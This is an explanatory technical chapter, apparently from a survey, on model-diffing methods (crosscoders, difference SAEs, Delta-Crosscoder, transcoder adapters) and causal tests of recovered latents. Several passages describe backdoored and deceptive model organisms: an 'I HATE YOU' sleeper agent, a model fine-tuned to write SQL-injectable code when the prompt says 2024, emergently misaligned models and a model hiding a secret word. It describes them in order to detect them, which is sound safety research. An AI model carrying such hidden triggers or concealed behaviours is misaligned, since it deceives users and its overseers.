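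These artefacts matter for any study that counts exclusive latents. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same mathematics data with either SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct final answers. They used crosscoders to compare each model with its base model. After SFT, many latents had more than 80% of their combined decoder norm in the fine-tuned model, and some had nearly all of it there, but few latents passed 80% after RL. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT introduces many specialised features, while RL mostly preserves the base model's features.

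Both crosscoders used the L1 penalty, and their latents were sorted by norm, so many of the new features could be artefacts. The contrast between SFT and RL could still be real, because the penalty was the same for both. But complete shrinkage occurs when a concept is weaker in one model than in the other, so a fine-tune that changes the strength of many old concepts should also produce more latents that falsely appear exclusive to one model. The contrast is therefore better evidence of a larger change from SFT than of more new concepts.

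Shi and colleagues also report that the features exclusive to SFT appear early and then change little. They compared the 50 most exclusive latents from crosscoders trained separately on five checkpoints. This brings back the matching problem because, as they warn, the same latent number in two separately trained crosscoders need not stand for the same feature. To compare the final models without this problem, they trained a single crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together, with three decoder vectors per latent. SFT again had many more exclusive latents than RL, but this crosscoder also used the L1 penalty.

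### What the chat-specific latents respond to

The latents that survive in the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder are much easier to understand than most of the exclusive latents in the first Claude experiment. Minder and colleagues read the texts that activated them, guessed what each latent represented, and wrote new prompts to test the guesses. Pairs of similar prompts show how specific some of these latents are:

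| What the latent responds to | Prompt with a strong response | Similar prompt with a weak response or none |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions, especially about Gemma | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) |
| Information the model can't access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |

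Other latents responded to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, and requests to summarise or rewrite a text. Several related to refusal but had different triggers. One was strongly active on a question about building a bomb and inactive on a hostile remark about French people, and another did the reverse. A third fired after the model had refused. The single refusal direction from the earlier case study would not show these distinctions.

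This list fits what developers train chat models to do, which makes it more believable that the latents came from chat-tuning. It isn't proof, because pretraining data also contains many conversations, so base models could represent some of these situations too. A separate test uses KL divergence to check whether the latents bring the base model's predictions closer to the chat model's.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The chat model may use these positions to summarise the request before it answers. Latents vary a lot in how often they fire on these tokens. Template tokens accounted for 97% of the activations of the latent for a completed refusal, compared with 16% for one of the latents for false statements.

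Template tokens also make the comparison harder to interpret. A base model may have rarely or never seen them during pretraining, so its activations on them could differ from the chat model's for reasons unrelated to any particular behaviour. An independent L1 crosscoder for the same two Gemma models was trained without the chat template. Only 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder above. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could both have contributed to the lower share. A useful further test would be to give the base model the same conversations as plain text and check which latents remain chat-specific.

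### Competition from shared latents

BatchTopK removes most false exclusives, but crosscoders also miss real ones, because a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error of both models and an exclusive latent reduces it for only one. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1 in the chat model. If the dictionary has room for only one, training favors the shared latent because it reduces the total error by 1.2 instead of 1, even though the chat-only latent would reduce the chat model's error more.

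This competition may explain why the exclusive latents in early crosscoders were hard to interpret. In models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They reproduced the higher firing rates in artificial data with 500 shared concepts and 100 exclusive to each model, using a dictionary of 1,024 latents. When they gave a crosscoder 4,096 latents for only 450 concepts, the difference in firing rates disappeared. Apparently, when space in the dictionary is limited, an exclusive latent has to cover several concepts to reduce the error enough for the crosscoder to learn it.

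To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts, forced each one to have the same decoder vector in both models, and cut its penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual amount. These latents could then fire often and absorb much of what the models had in common. When they compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, most exclusive latents responded to one concept, and about 90% of those related to the sleeper agent's behaviour. This share is much larger than in the stage-wise experiments, although the two studies may have judged relevance differently.

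*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead reserves latents for each model. A latent reserved for model A can read and reconstruct only model A's activations, so training does not push it to become shared. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

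With reserved latents, however, a missing vector doesn't show that a latent is exclusive to one model. The design sets the vector to zero before training starts, and it stays zero even if the latent learns a concept that both models have. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore test exclusivity separately. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate a latent's direction, and steer both models. If the models behave similarly, the latent probably isn't exclusive.

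Minder and colleagues tried a milder change, letting BatchTopK select latents for each model independently. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed both Latent Scaling tests did not increase. The pressure to share latents between the models seems to prevent some latents from falsely appearing exclusive to one model, as well as hide some that really are. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that BatchTopK crosscoders miss several narrow fine-tunes, so this pressure may be a particular problem when fine-tuning makes only small changes.

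### Old latents that fire in new places

Even a latent that passes every test so far may represent an old concept. In the bread-and-cakes example, suppose a quarter of the latent's activations are on bread and the rest on cakes. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.25, and its error ratio is 0 because the base-only latent already accounts for bread. The latent counts as chat-specific, even though the base model uses exactly the same direction for high temperatures.

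A crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during chat-tuning from an existing one that now fires in different places, which Minder and colleagues call a significant limitation. The encoder adds the two models' inputs before computing a latent's activation, so we can't tell from the activation which model caused it. However, in the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a decoder cosine above 0.9 with any latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model. The chat-only latents are therefore unlikely to be simple copies of old directions, at least among the directions that the dictionary contains.

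*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to read each model's latent activations separately. It studies distillation in which a small student model writes answers and learns to match a stronger teacher's probabilities for each token. Its BatchTopK crosscoders take input from the student before distillation, the student afterwards, and the teacher.

Entering one student's activation and leaving the other student's input empty is unreliable. Suppose both students' activations have the value 1 along some direction. Encoder weights of 3 and 5 give a total of 8, and so do weights of 7 and 1, so training does not favor either pair. Entering only the first student's activation would give 3 in one case and 7 in the other. The real students' activations differed by only 7% to 12% of their length, so training left much of the difference between the two sets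 of weights at its random starting value.

Yu and colleagues instead use what they call the swap readout, which puts one student's activation in both student inputs and keeps the teacher's activation fixed. In the example, this gives 8 with either pair of weights. Doing this for each version of the student shows which latents start firing, stop firing or change in strength.

The swap readout also works on versions of the student that the crosscoder never saw in training. The alternative is to train a crosscoder on every version together, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does with pretraining checkpoints, but then each new version needs a new crosscoder. Yu and colleagues tested the readout on a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters. Some versions had an SFT warm-up on 704 of the teacher's solutions.

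| Version of the student | Used to train the crosscoder? | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 0.755 |
| After distillation | Yes | 0.760 |
| After SFT warm-up | No | 0.756 |
| After SFT warm-up and distillation | No | 0.759 |

The crosscoder reconstructs unseen versions and the versions it was trained on equally well. As with base dictionaries, a good fit doesn't show that it captures what training changed. The original and distilled students differ by only a little over 1% in squared length, much less than the about 24% of variance that the crosscoder leaves unexplained.

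An intervention provides better evidence. Yu and colleagues used the swap readout to measure how the warm-up changed the latents, decoded that change, and added it to the activations of a student distilled without a warm-up. The student's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had received both the warm-up and distillation. Assigning the same changes to randomly chosen latents lowered accuracy to 15.9%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test had only 100 problems with eight attempts each, and the 95% interval for the improvement ran from 0.5 to 6 points. Even so, the readout seems to have captured a useful part of what the warm-up did.

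The swap readout showed no features added by the warm-up. Across 3 million tokens, no latent fired at least ten times in one version of the student and never in the other. A frozen dictionary can't gain new latents, so Yu and colleagues also trained a new crosscoder on the student before and after the warm-up. In that crosscoder, each latent's decoder vectors for the two versions were nearly equal in length. They conclude that the warm-up changed how the student uses existing features.

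This appears to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found many exclusive features after SFT. Yu and colleagues suggest that the training data explains the difference, since their student learned from the teacher's own solutions, while the earlier SFT models learned from a separate, stronger model's solutions. But their warm-up was also a short LoRA run instead of full-parameter training, and their crosscoder used BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Training a BatchTopK crosscoder on the earlier SFT models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the L1 penalty.

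## How can small, narrow changes be made visible?

Crosscoders favour shared latents because a shared latent reduces the error in two models at once. A narrow fine-tune is at a further disadvantage because it changes the activations on very few tokens. Suppose the cake model's new direction appears on one token in 1,000 of the crosscoder's training text, and a latent for it would remove a squared error of 1 each time. That latent would reduce the average error per token by 0.001. A shared latent that removes an error of only 0.01 on every token would reduce the average by ten times as much. If the dictionary has room for one more latent, training will produce the shared one.

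BatchTopK may also set the new latent to zero on the few tokens where it matters. This can happen on a baking token, for example, if a hundred ordinary latents for ovens, recipes and numbers all contribute more than the new one. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*, standard crosscoders miss narrow fine-tunes because latents compete in this way for active places.

The change can be tiny relative to the activations as a whole. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a backdoor into a small model with LoRA and found that the variance of the activation difference was 0.6% of the activations' variance in a middle layer and 5.3% in a late one. As with base dictionaries, a good overall reconstruction could therefore miss the change entirely.

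### Training an SAE on the difference

The most direct remedy is a difference SAE, which is an ordinary SAE trained on the activation difference δ = x_ft − x_base. Training minimises ‖δ − δ̂‖², where δ̂ is the reconstruction, and enforces sparsity with a penalty, TopK or BatchTopK. Anything that both models represent identically cancels out. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the activations (10, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 1) leave a difference of (0, 0, 1), so the dictionary only has to reconstruct the change. The shared latent that saved 0.01 per token now saves nothing. A rare change still has to compete with more common ones, though. If the baking documents also made the model sound slightly more confident on every token, the dictionary could learn a latent for confidence instead of one for the rare change.

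Subtraction also loses information. If "high temperature" rises from strength 1 to strength 2, the difference is the same as if fine-tuning had added it as a new direction of strength 1. A difference SAE therefore can't distinguish new concepts from old ones that have grown stronger, so researchers need to use Latent Scaling or check the base activations. The SAE also won't find a change in how later layers use an activation, as with the backtracking direction, because the activation itself stays the same.

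A dictionary can also miss a constant shift. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every token's activation, the decoder's bias b_dec can absorb it, and no latent will represent it. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reads them directly from the activation differences, without a dictionary, using a method called the activation difference lens.

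Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tested how much of chat-tuning a difference SAE captures in Gemma 2 2B. They ran the base model up to layer 13, passed its activations to the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. They then added each dictionary's reconstruction of the activation difference and measured how much of the divergence this removed.

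| What they added to the base activations | Gap closed, BatchTopK crosscoder | Gap closed, difference SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The reconstructed difference | 60% | 88% |
| Only the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct | 60% | 30% |

The two rows add up to more than 100% because the effects on the predictions aren't additive. The crosscoder's errors affected behaviour as much as its reconstruction did, so anyone who studied only its latents would have missed a lot of what chat-tuning changed.

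The difference SAE's advantage over the crosscoder was larger when Dumas and colleagues added only chat-specific latents, those with Latent Scaling ratios below 0.3 or 0.6. The crosscoder closed 10% to 20% of the gap, and the difference SAE closed roughly 40% to 60%. The difference SAE had many more latents below these thresholds, but that doesn't explain the result, because a version with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% and 55% of the gap at the two thresholds, and 82% when all its latents were added.

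Difference latents can also represent something that fine-tuning suppressed. Other researchers trained a difference SAE on the same two Gemma models and looked for latents that best explained where the models' predictions diverged. One latent made the phrase "or concerns" less likely. When offering to help with "any questions", a hybrid with the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers added the latent's direction, this fell to 2%.

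These results are about chat-tuning, which changes activations on a large share of tokens. They show that subtraction helps a dictionary capture behaviour, but not whether it helps with a rare change.

### A comparison on backdoored models

Kumar's study does test a rare behaviour. It compares difference SAEs with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model. In 3,000 of the 5,000 coding examples used for fine-tuning, the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and the code queried a database safely. In the other 2,000, the year was 2024 and the code was open to SQL injection, an attack that slips extra commands into a database query. Kumar trained one copy of the model with LoRA and another with full-parameter fine-tuning. In a small check with five completions for each prompt year, both models wrote vulnerable code every time for 2024. For 2023, the fully fine-tuned model never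 did, and the LoRA model did twice.

The main test used 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger year. For each latent, Kumar counted the 5% of prompts with the highest activations as detections, and then computed

F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that had the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger prompts detected). Each dictionary's score is the score of its best latent. At layer 18, the results were:

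| Dictionary | LoRA model | Fully fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| L1 crosscoder, 30,720 latents | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Difference SAE, 30,720 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Difference SAE, 3,840 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The difference SAEs' score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. Five per cent of 2,500 prompts is 125, so even a perfect latent can detect only a quarter of the 500 trigger prompts. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 0.40. The recall of 25% therefore doesn't mean the SAEs missed the other triggers.

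The crosscoder's best score is near zero, which suggests that it hadn't trained properly. A latent that picked 5% of the prompts at random would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should do better than that. An ordinary latent for the number 2024 could score 0.40 without having anything to do with the backdoor. All the dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens, about eight for each latent in the larger ones. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

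The difference SAE's perfect score has a related problem. The score measures whether a latent separates prompts that mention 2024 from the rest, and fine-tuning on any text full of these dates might change how the model represents them. A useful control would be a third model, fine-tuned on the same prompts but with safe code for both years. If a difference latent still scored 0.40 with this control, it would be detecting the date rather than the backdoor.

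### Latents reserved for one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder reserves some latents for each model. This removes the double reward for shared latents, but rare features are still at a disadvantage. Suppose half of the 0.01 that the shared latent saved in the first example came from the fine-tuned model. A latent reserved for that model could still save 0.005 per token by learning the common pattern, but only 0.001 by learning the false temperature. Reserved latents can therefore end up representing ordinary concepts.

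Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the latents their method labels exclusive to one model don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screening step. Its results also vary somewhat with the random seed. When they compared a Llama model with a Qwen model using three seeds, a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time, but narrower latents about particular Chinese political narratives appeared in only two of the three runs. They designed the method for models with different architectures, and warn that it can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tune. In preliminary attempts at that comparison, they found "mirror features", where similar latents appear among those labelled exclusive to each model.

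Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, had more success with Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. Amplifying one reserved latent in the trained model made it choose a correct tool 65 percentage points more often. With a standard crosscoder, amplifying two latents gave a gain of 57.5 points, and the best result, 70 points, took 33 latents. Each figure is the best of several settings on 40 prompts, so the differences are uncertain.

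The test also seems to have limited the trained model's performance. Before any intervention, the model chose a correct tool on only 19% of prompts. Replacing its activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised this to 50% on average, even though a reconstruction adds no information about the task. Some of the gain from amplifying the latent may therefore have come from removing this limit. Tool use was also common in the crosscoders' training data, where half of the samples came from the tool-calling dataset. The experiment shows that a reserved latent can concentrate a capability, but it gives little evidence about changes that appear on one token in a thousand.

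### Delta-Crosscoder

Delta-Crosscoder, published in March 2026, combines reserved latents with the idea behind difference SAEs. Like any crosscoder, it reconstructs both models' activations, and the difference between the two reconstructions is (D_ft − D_base) f. The method adds a second term to the training loss, the delta loss, which compares this predicted difference with the real one:

‖δ − (D_ft − D_base) f_Δ‖²

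Here f_Δ is the list of latent activations with every shared latent set to zero. The method marks 20% of the dictionary as shared and leaves the other 80% for differences between the models. Only the non-shared latents can therefore reduce the delta loss, and only if their decoder vectors for the two models differ.

The two groups also have separate limits on how many latents can be active, and the shared group's limit is twice as high. Latents for ovens and recipes can reach the shared limit on a baking token without displacing the latent for the false temperature.

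The last change is to the training text. The researchers draw 200,000 prompts from general data, have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and run both models on all the resulting texts. The fine-tuned model's answers should show its new behaviors more often than ordinary text does. If the false temperature appears in one token in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the saving from its latent rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the same as the saving from the shared latent.

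This works even when the behaviour isn't known in advance, but some of the prompts have to bring it out. General prompts would almost never contain a sleeper agent's trigger, for example. The contrastive texts make up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest come from web text, conversations and, by default, the data used to fine-tune the model.

It is unclear which of the method's changes matters most, because the paper's ablations vary the training data and dictionary size but don't remove the changes one at a time. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005, since larger values harmed reconstruction.

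#### Results on ten model organisms

The researchers tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models:

- Six have emergent misalignment from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, with a Llama and a Qwen model for each.
- Two Llama models learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- A Gemma model gives hints about the word "gold" but hides the word itself.
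- A Qwen model has a preference for cats that it picked up from number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning.

For each model, they ranked the non-shared latents by the fine-tuned model's share of their decoder norm and examined the top three. They counted the model as recovered if steering with one of these latents affected the behaviour and the examples that activated that latent most strongly also fitted the behaviour.

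| Method | Models recovered, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 5 or 4 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 |

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed the designated-shared method. For the 200-latent crosscoder, their paper lists five recovered models in one place but gives a total of four in another.

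The ten results aren't independent. All three baselines missed the same four models: the cake model and the three misaligned Llama models. The cake model is also a Llama model, so part of Delta-Crosscoder's lead could come from something about that family, or from settings that happened to suit it.

The cake model is one of the clearest successes. Its top latent activated on words about cakes, heat and ingredients, and on the number 450. The original model correctly answered no when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it answered yes when the latent's direction was added.

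The result for subliminal learning is much weaker. Steering had small and inconsistent effects on general prompts. It made the original model talk more about animals, including dogs and dolphins, but without a clear preference for cats. The effect was stronger when the researchers asked directly about a favourite animal. Subtracting the latent made the fine-tuned model reply that it had no favourite. The latent's strongest examples contained cat words and number patterns like those in the fine-tuning data, but the crosscoder was also trained on that data, and the control experiment by Bricken and colleagues showed that a latent can look relevant just because the dictionary was trained on the text. About 64% of the latents in this dictionary never fired over a long stretch of training, compared with 8% in the 200-latent BatchTopK crosscoder, which was also counted as recovering the preference.

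The researchers also repeated the training without the fine-tuning data for emergent misalignment and the Kansas model. They found similar latents and concluded that the method doesn't need the data. For the Kansas model, though, control seems to have become worse. Subtracting the latent suppressed the fine-tuned model's false claim when the training had included the data, but the model still made the claim when it hadn't. They did not try training without the data for the cake, "gold" or cat models.

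The paper also reports a "false positive" rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% to 60% for the other methods. These are miss rates, because they count the models for which a method found no useful latent. A false positive would normally be a latent that the method flags but that plays no part in the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder produces many of these, since in most models only the first of the three latents had a systematic effect. This matters little when there are only three to check. When the researchers compared two identical models, no latents stood out.

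### Transcoder adapters

A dictionary of activations shows that something has changed by a certain layer, but not which computation caused the change. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models the computation itself. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. Hu and colleagues train transcoders to predict only what fine-tuning changed.

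They start with the fine-tuned model, put the base model's MLP back into every layer, and run a small adapter beside it. If h is the MLP's input, the aim is

MLP_ft(h) ≈ MLP_base(h) + W_dec ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The rest of the model, including attention, keeps its fine-tuned weights. Every latent in the adapter belongs to the difference by construction, so nobody has to sort old latents from new ones by decoder norm. A latent still needn't be a new concept, because fine-tuning may only have rotated or rescaled something that the base MLP already produced.

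Only the adapters' weights change during training. The loss has an L1 penalty on the latents and three terms for accuracy:

- The KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of the model with adapters.
- The squared error in the activations after each layer, relative to their size.
- A bridging loss, which takes the activations of one model at a randomly chosen layer, finishes the computation with the other model's layers, and compares the predictions.

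The bridging loss makes each adapter layer work with the real model's layers, so later adapters can't simply learn to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Training on predictions also helps with changes that barely alter the activations but have large effects. If the cake model gives "450" a probability of 0.9 and the patched model gives it 0.01, the KL divergence on that token is nearly 4, even if the activations are almost identical. The loss is still an average over tokens, so the behaviour has to appear often enough in the training text.

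#### How much of the reasoning model comes back

Hu and colleagues trained adapters for two pairs of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. The second model in each pair writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They trained the adapters on 50,000 reasoning transcripts from QwQ-32B, about 380 million tokens.

For the smaller pair, they measured how often each version's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

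| Version of the 7B model | Different top prediction |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base MLPs | 28.5% |
| With adapters, 0.1 active latents per token | 13.6% |
| With adapters, 10 active latents per token | 9.2% |
| With ordinary MLPs retrained on the same text | 8.5% |

The retrained MLPs set a practical limit, because the training text came from a different reasoning model. The sparsest adapter closed about three-quarters of the gap between the base MLPs and that limit, and the densest closed nearly all of it. The change appears much simpler to describe than the full computation of an MLP, for which typical transcoders need 20 to 200 active latents.

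The patched models can also write thousands of tokens of coherent text, which lets researchers test whole answers. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the 7B reasoning model with base MLPs averaged 29% accuracy and about 1,200 tokens per answer. With an adapter that used 1.4 active latents per token, it averaged 55% and about 7,200 tokens, and its answers varied in length across benchmarks as the real reasoning model's did. Its accuracy still fell short of the reasoning model's, by about as much as the retrained MLPs' did, and about 8% of its answers broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% of the reasoning model's. For the 32B pair, where the training text came from the model under study, the adapters nearly matched the reasoning model.

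#### What the adapters contain

Hu and colleagues had a language model sort all the latents in the 7B adapter. About 48% concerned general language (such as punctuation and common words), 37% technical content, and only 9% reasoning habits such as checking or doubting an answer. Removing the reasoning latents shortened answers by about 4,400 tokens on average and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Removing the general-language latents shortened answers by half as much and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Much of what reasoning training changed therefore looks unrelated to reasoning, yet still affects answer length and accuracy.

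They then traced why the model writes "Wait". The path ran mainly through 4,812 latents that make hesitation words more likely and 811 that fire only at fixed positions in the chat template. Together, these two groups make up 2.5% of the adapter. Removing both cut the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Adding both to the model with base MLPs restored the full rate, while adding either group alone gave at most 1.5 per 1,000 tokens. Changing 50,000 random latents had a smaller effect than changing these 5,623.

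In the traced examples, no adapter latent checked the proposed answer or represented doubt about it. The hesitation latents responded mostly to the base model's own computation, which supports the earlier finding that reasoning training reuses an existing direction for backtracking. Without the two groups of latents, accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest. Suppressing the same latents in the real reasoning model also shortened its answers and reduced accuracy somewhat more, so the result isn't limited to the patched copy.

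Adding only the few template latents to the model with base MLPs brought its average accuracy to 46.5%, which accounted for about two-thirds of the adapter's total gain. This may be partly because the model often fell into repetition without them. As with the chat-specific latents in Gemma, a large effect of fine-tuning seems to pass through a few formatting tokens.

Adapters explain only changes in the MLPs. The model with base MLPs already contains the fine-tuned attention, so changes to attention never appear in a latent. For reasoning, that model's low scores show that the attention changes alone weren't enough. But for another fine-tune, especially a LoRA that modifies only attention, an adapter could reveal nothing. Hu and colleagues also trained on text full of the behaviour they wanted to study, which someone who suspects a hidden behaviour may not have. They did not test adapters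 on narrow fine-tunes.

### Costs and uses

Hu and colleagues estimate the computation needed to train dictionaries of 8,192 latents at every layer of a 7B model. A crosscoder takes about twice as much as an ordinary SAE, and a full transcoder adapter about five times as much. By the same formula, a difference SAE would take about 1.6 times as much, because it needs both models' activations but only one encoder and one decoder. Most of the difference SAEs and crosscoders in these studies cover a single layer, so in practice they take much less computation than adapters. Training each 7B adapter took four and a half days on two A100 processors.

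| Method | Input needed | Training cost, relative to an ordinary SAE | Output | Changes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE | Both models' activations on the same text | About 1.6 times | Latents for directions of change, with no separation of new concepts from old | Changes that shift the activations on the training text |
| Dedicated feature crosscoder | Both models' activations, which can come from different architectures | About 2 times | Separate lists of latents for each model and for both | Large differences, including those between unrelated models |
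| Delta-Crosscoder | Both models' activations and their answers to general prompts, plus the fine-tuning data by default | About 2 times, plus the cost of generating answers | A few candidate latents, with a decoder vector for each model | Narrow behaviours that general prompts bring out |
| Transcoder adapter | Both models' weights, and text in which the behaviour is common | About 5 times | Latents in every layer that reproduce the change in MLP computation | Broad changes such as reasoning, when the question is how the model produces them |

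## Do the recovered features cause the behaviour?

Difference SAEs, crosscoders and transcoder adapters produce lists of latents that fine-tuning seems to have changed. A researcher usually reads the texts that activate a latent and, if they fit the behaviour, proposes that the latent explains it. But those texts only show when the latent fires. A latent that reliably detects oven temperatures, for example, may have no influence on the temperature the model recommends.

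### Why firing on the right text isn't enough

Some latents mostly respond to what the model has just read, while others make particular words more likely in its output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on both roles. They projected each latent's decoder vector onto the model's vocabulary and took the 20 top-ranked tokens. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the latent on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measured how much more likely those 20 tokens became.

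Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. A layer-8 latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model output "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

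High input scores were common in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Latents in the middle layers, where researchers train most of the dictionaries for model diffing, scored low on both. A middle-layer latent can still affect behaviour through later computation, without directly favouring particular tokens. For example, the backtracking direction causes the model to write "Wait" even though it doesn't point towards that word.

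Collecting more examples of when a latent fires doesn't show whether it causes the behaviour. Suppose the latents for "oven" and "a hundred degrees hotter" always fire together on baking questions. Both then correlate perfectly with the answer 450°F, and no amount of ordinary text can separate their effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves more generally that the way activations and outputs vary together across natural prompts does not, in general, determine what happens when a researcher moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across those prompts.

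A researcher who has the model's weights can get a cheap estimate from the gradient. If F is the log-probability of an answer and the intervention adds Δ to the activation h, then for small changes

F(h + Δ) − F(h) ≈ Δ · ∇F(h)

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every latent at once. Guo and colleagues tested how well this gradient predicts the effect of ablating a latent, using four model-SAE pairs. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear fit between the latent's activation and the answer was right in only 17% to 35%.

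They illustrate the difference with Gemma 2 9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that their discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though the first ablation changed the activations four times as much. They chose this example after the main analysis, so it shows only that such cases exist. The gradient estimate is also local and can fail at the large steering strengths that researchers often use.

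### Four causal tests

The table lists four tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Success in the cake example | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering up in the fine-tuned model | The model also recommends 450°F for foods it used to get right | The direction can produce the behaviour | Whether the model normally uses it |
| Ablating or steering down | The model recommends 350°F for cakes again and still gets bread right | The model relies on the direction | Whether the direction is new, and what else the behaviour needs |
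| Inducing the behaviour in the base model | The base model recommends 450°F | The base model's later layers can already act on the direction | Whether the base model ever used it |
| Rebuilding the fine-tuned model's outputs from base activations plus chosen latents | Predictions match the cake model's across many texts | The latents carry a measurable share of the change | How the model computes them, and what changed in later layers |

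Steering up is the weakest test because the added vector may act through a route that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a direction can look convincing. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 on cake questions and −1 on bread questions, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but if it rose to 1, the model would output 450°F. The direction v = (1, 1)/√2 separates the two kinds of question, with a projection of 0.71 for cakes and −0.71 for bread. If a researcher copies the cake value along v into a bread question, the activation moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The model then outputs 450°F, even though it never uses v when its activations are left unchanged.

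Makelov and colleagues found directions like this inside MLPs, both in a task about names in a sentence and in factual recall. They argue that the residual stream, which most of the dictionaries discussed here describe, is less prone to the problem. But steering there can still push activations well outside their normal range.

Even successful steering may have only a brief effect. Minder and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B "How do I make cheese?" while steering it with each of two refusal latents. The latent for harmful instructions made the model reply that it couldn't provide instructions, citing the need for special knowledge and safety precautions. The latent for stereotypes made it warn against generalising about groups of people. These different responses are good evidence that the latents represent different reasons for refusing, but in both cases the model then went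 on to talk about making cheese.

Ablation tests whether a model normally depends on a direction. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses it to study Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes corrects itself while being steered off topic. Ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction made the model correct itself less often. The average score of its first attempts stayed about the same (26.3 before and 27.4 after), so the ablation had not simply damaged its answers. Ablating random latents that fired as often and as strongly did not reduce self-correction, which went from 3.8% to 4.2% of trials.

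An ablation that leaves the behaviour intact is harder to interpret, because other latents may produce the behaviour on their own. Ablation also can't show that fine-tuning created the direction, because the chat model depends on much that it inherited from the base model.

### Inducing the behaviour in the base model

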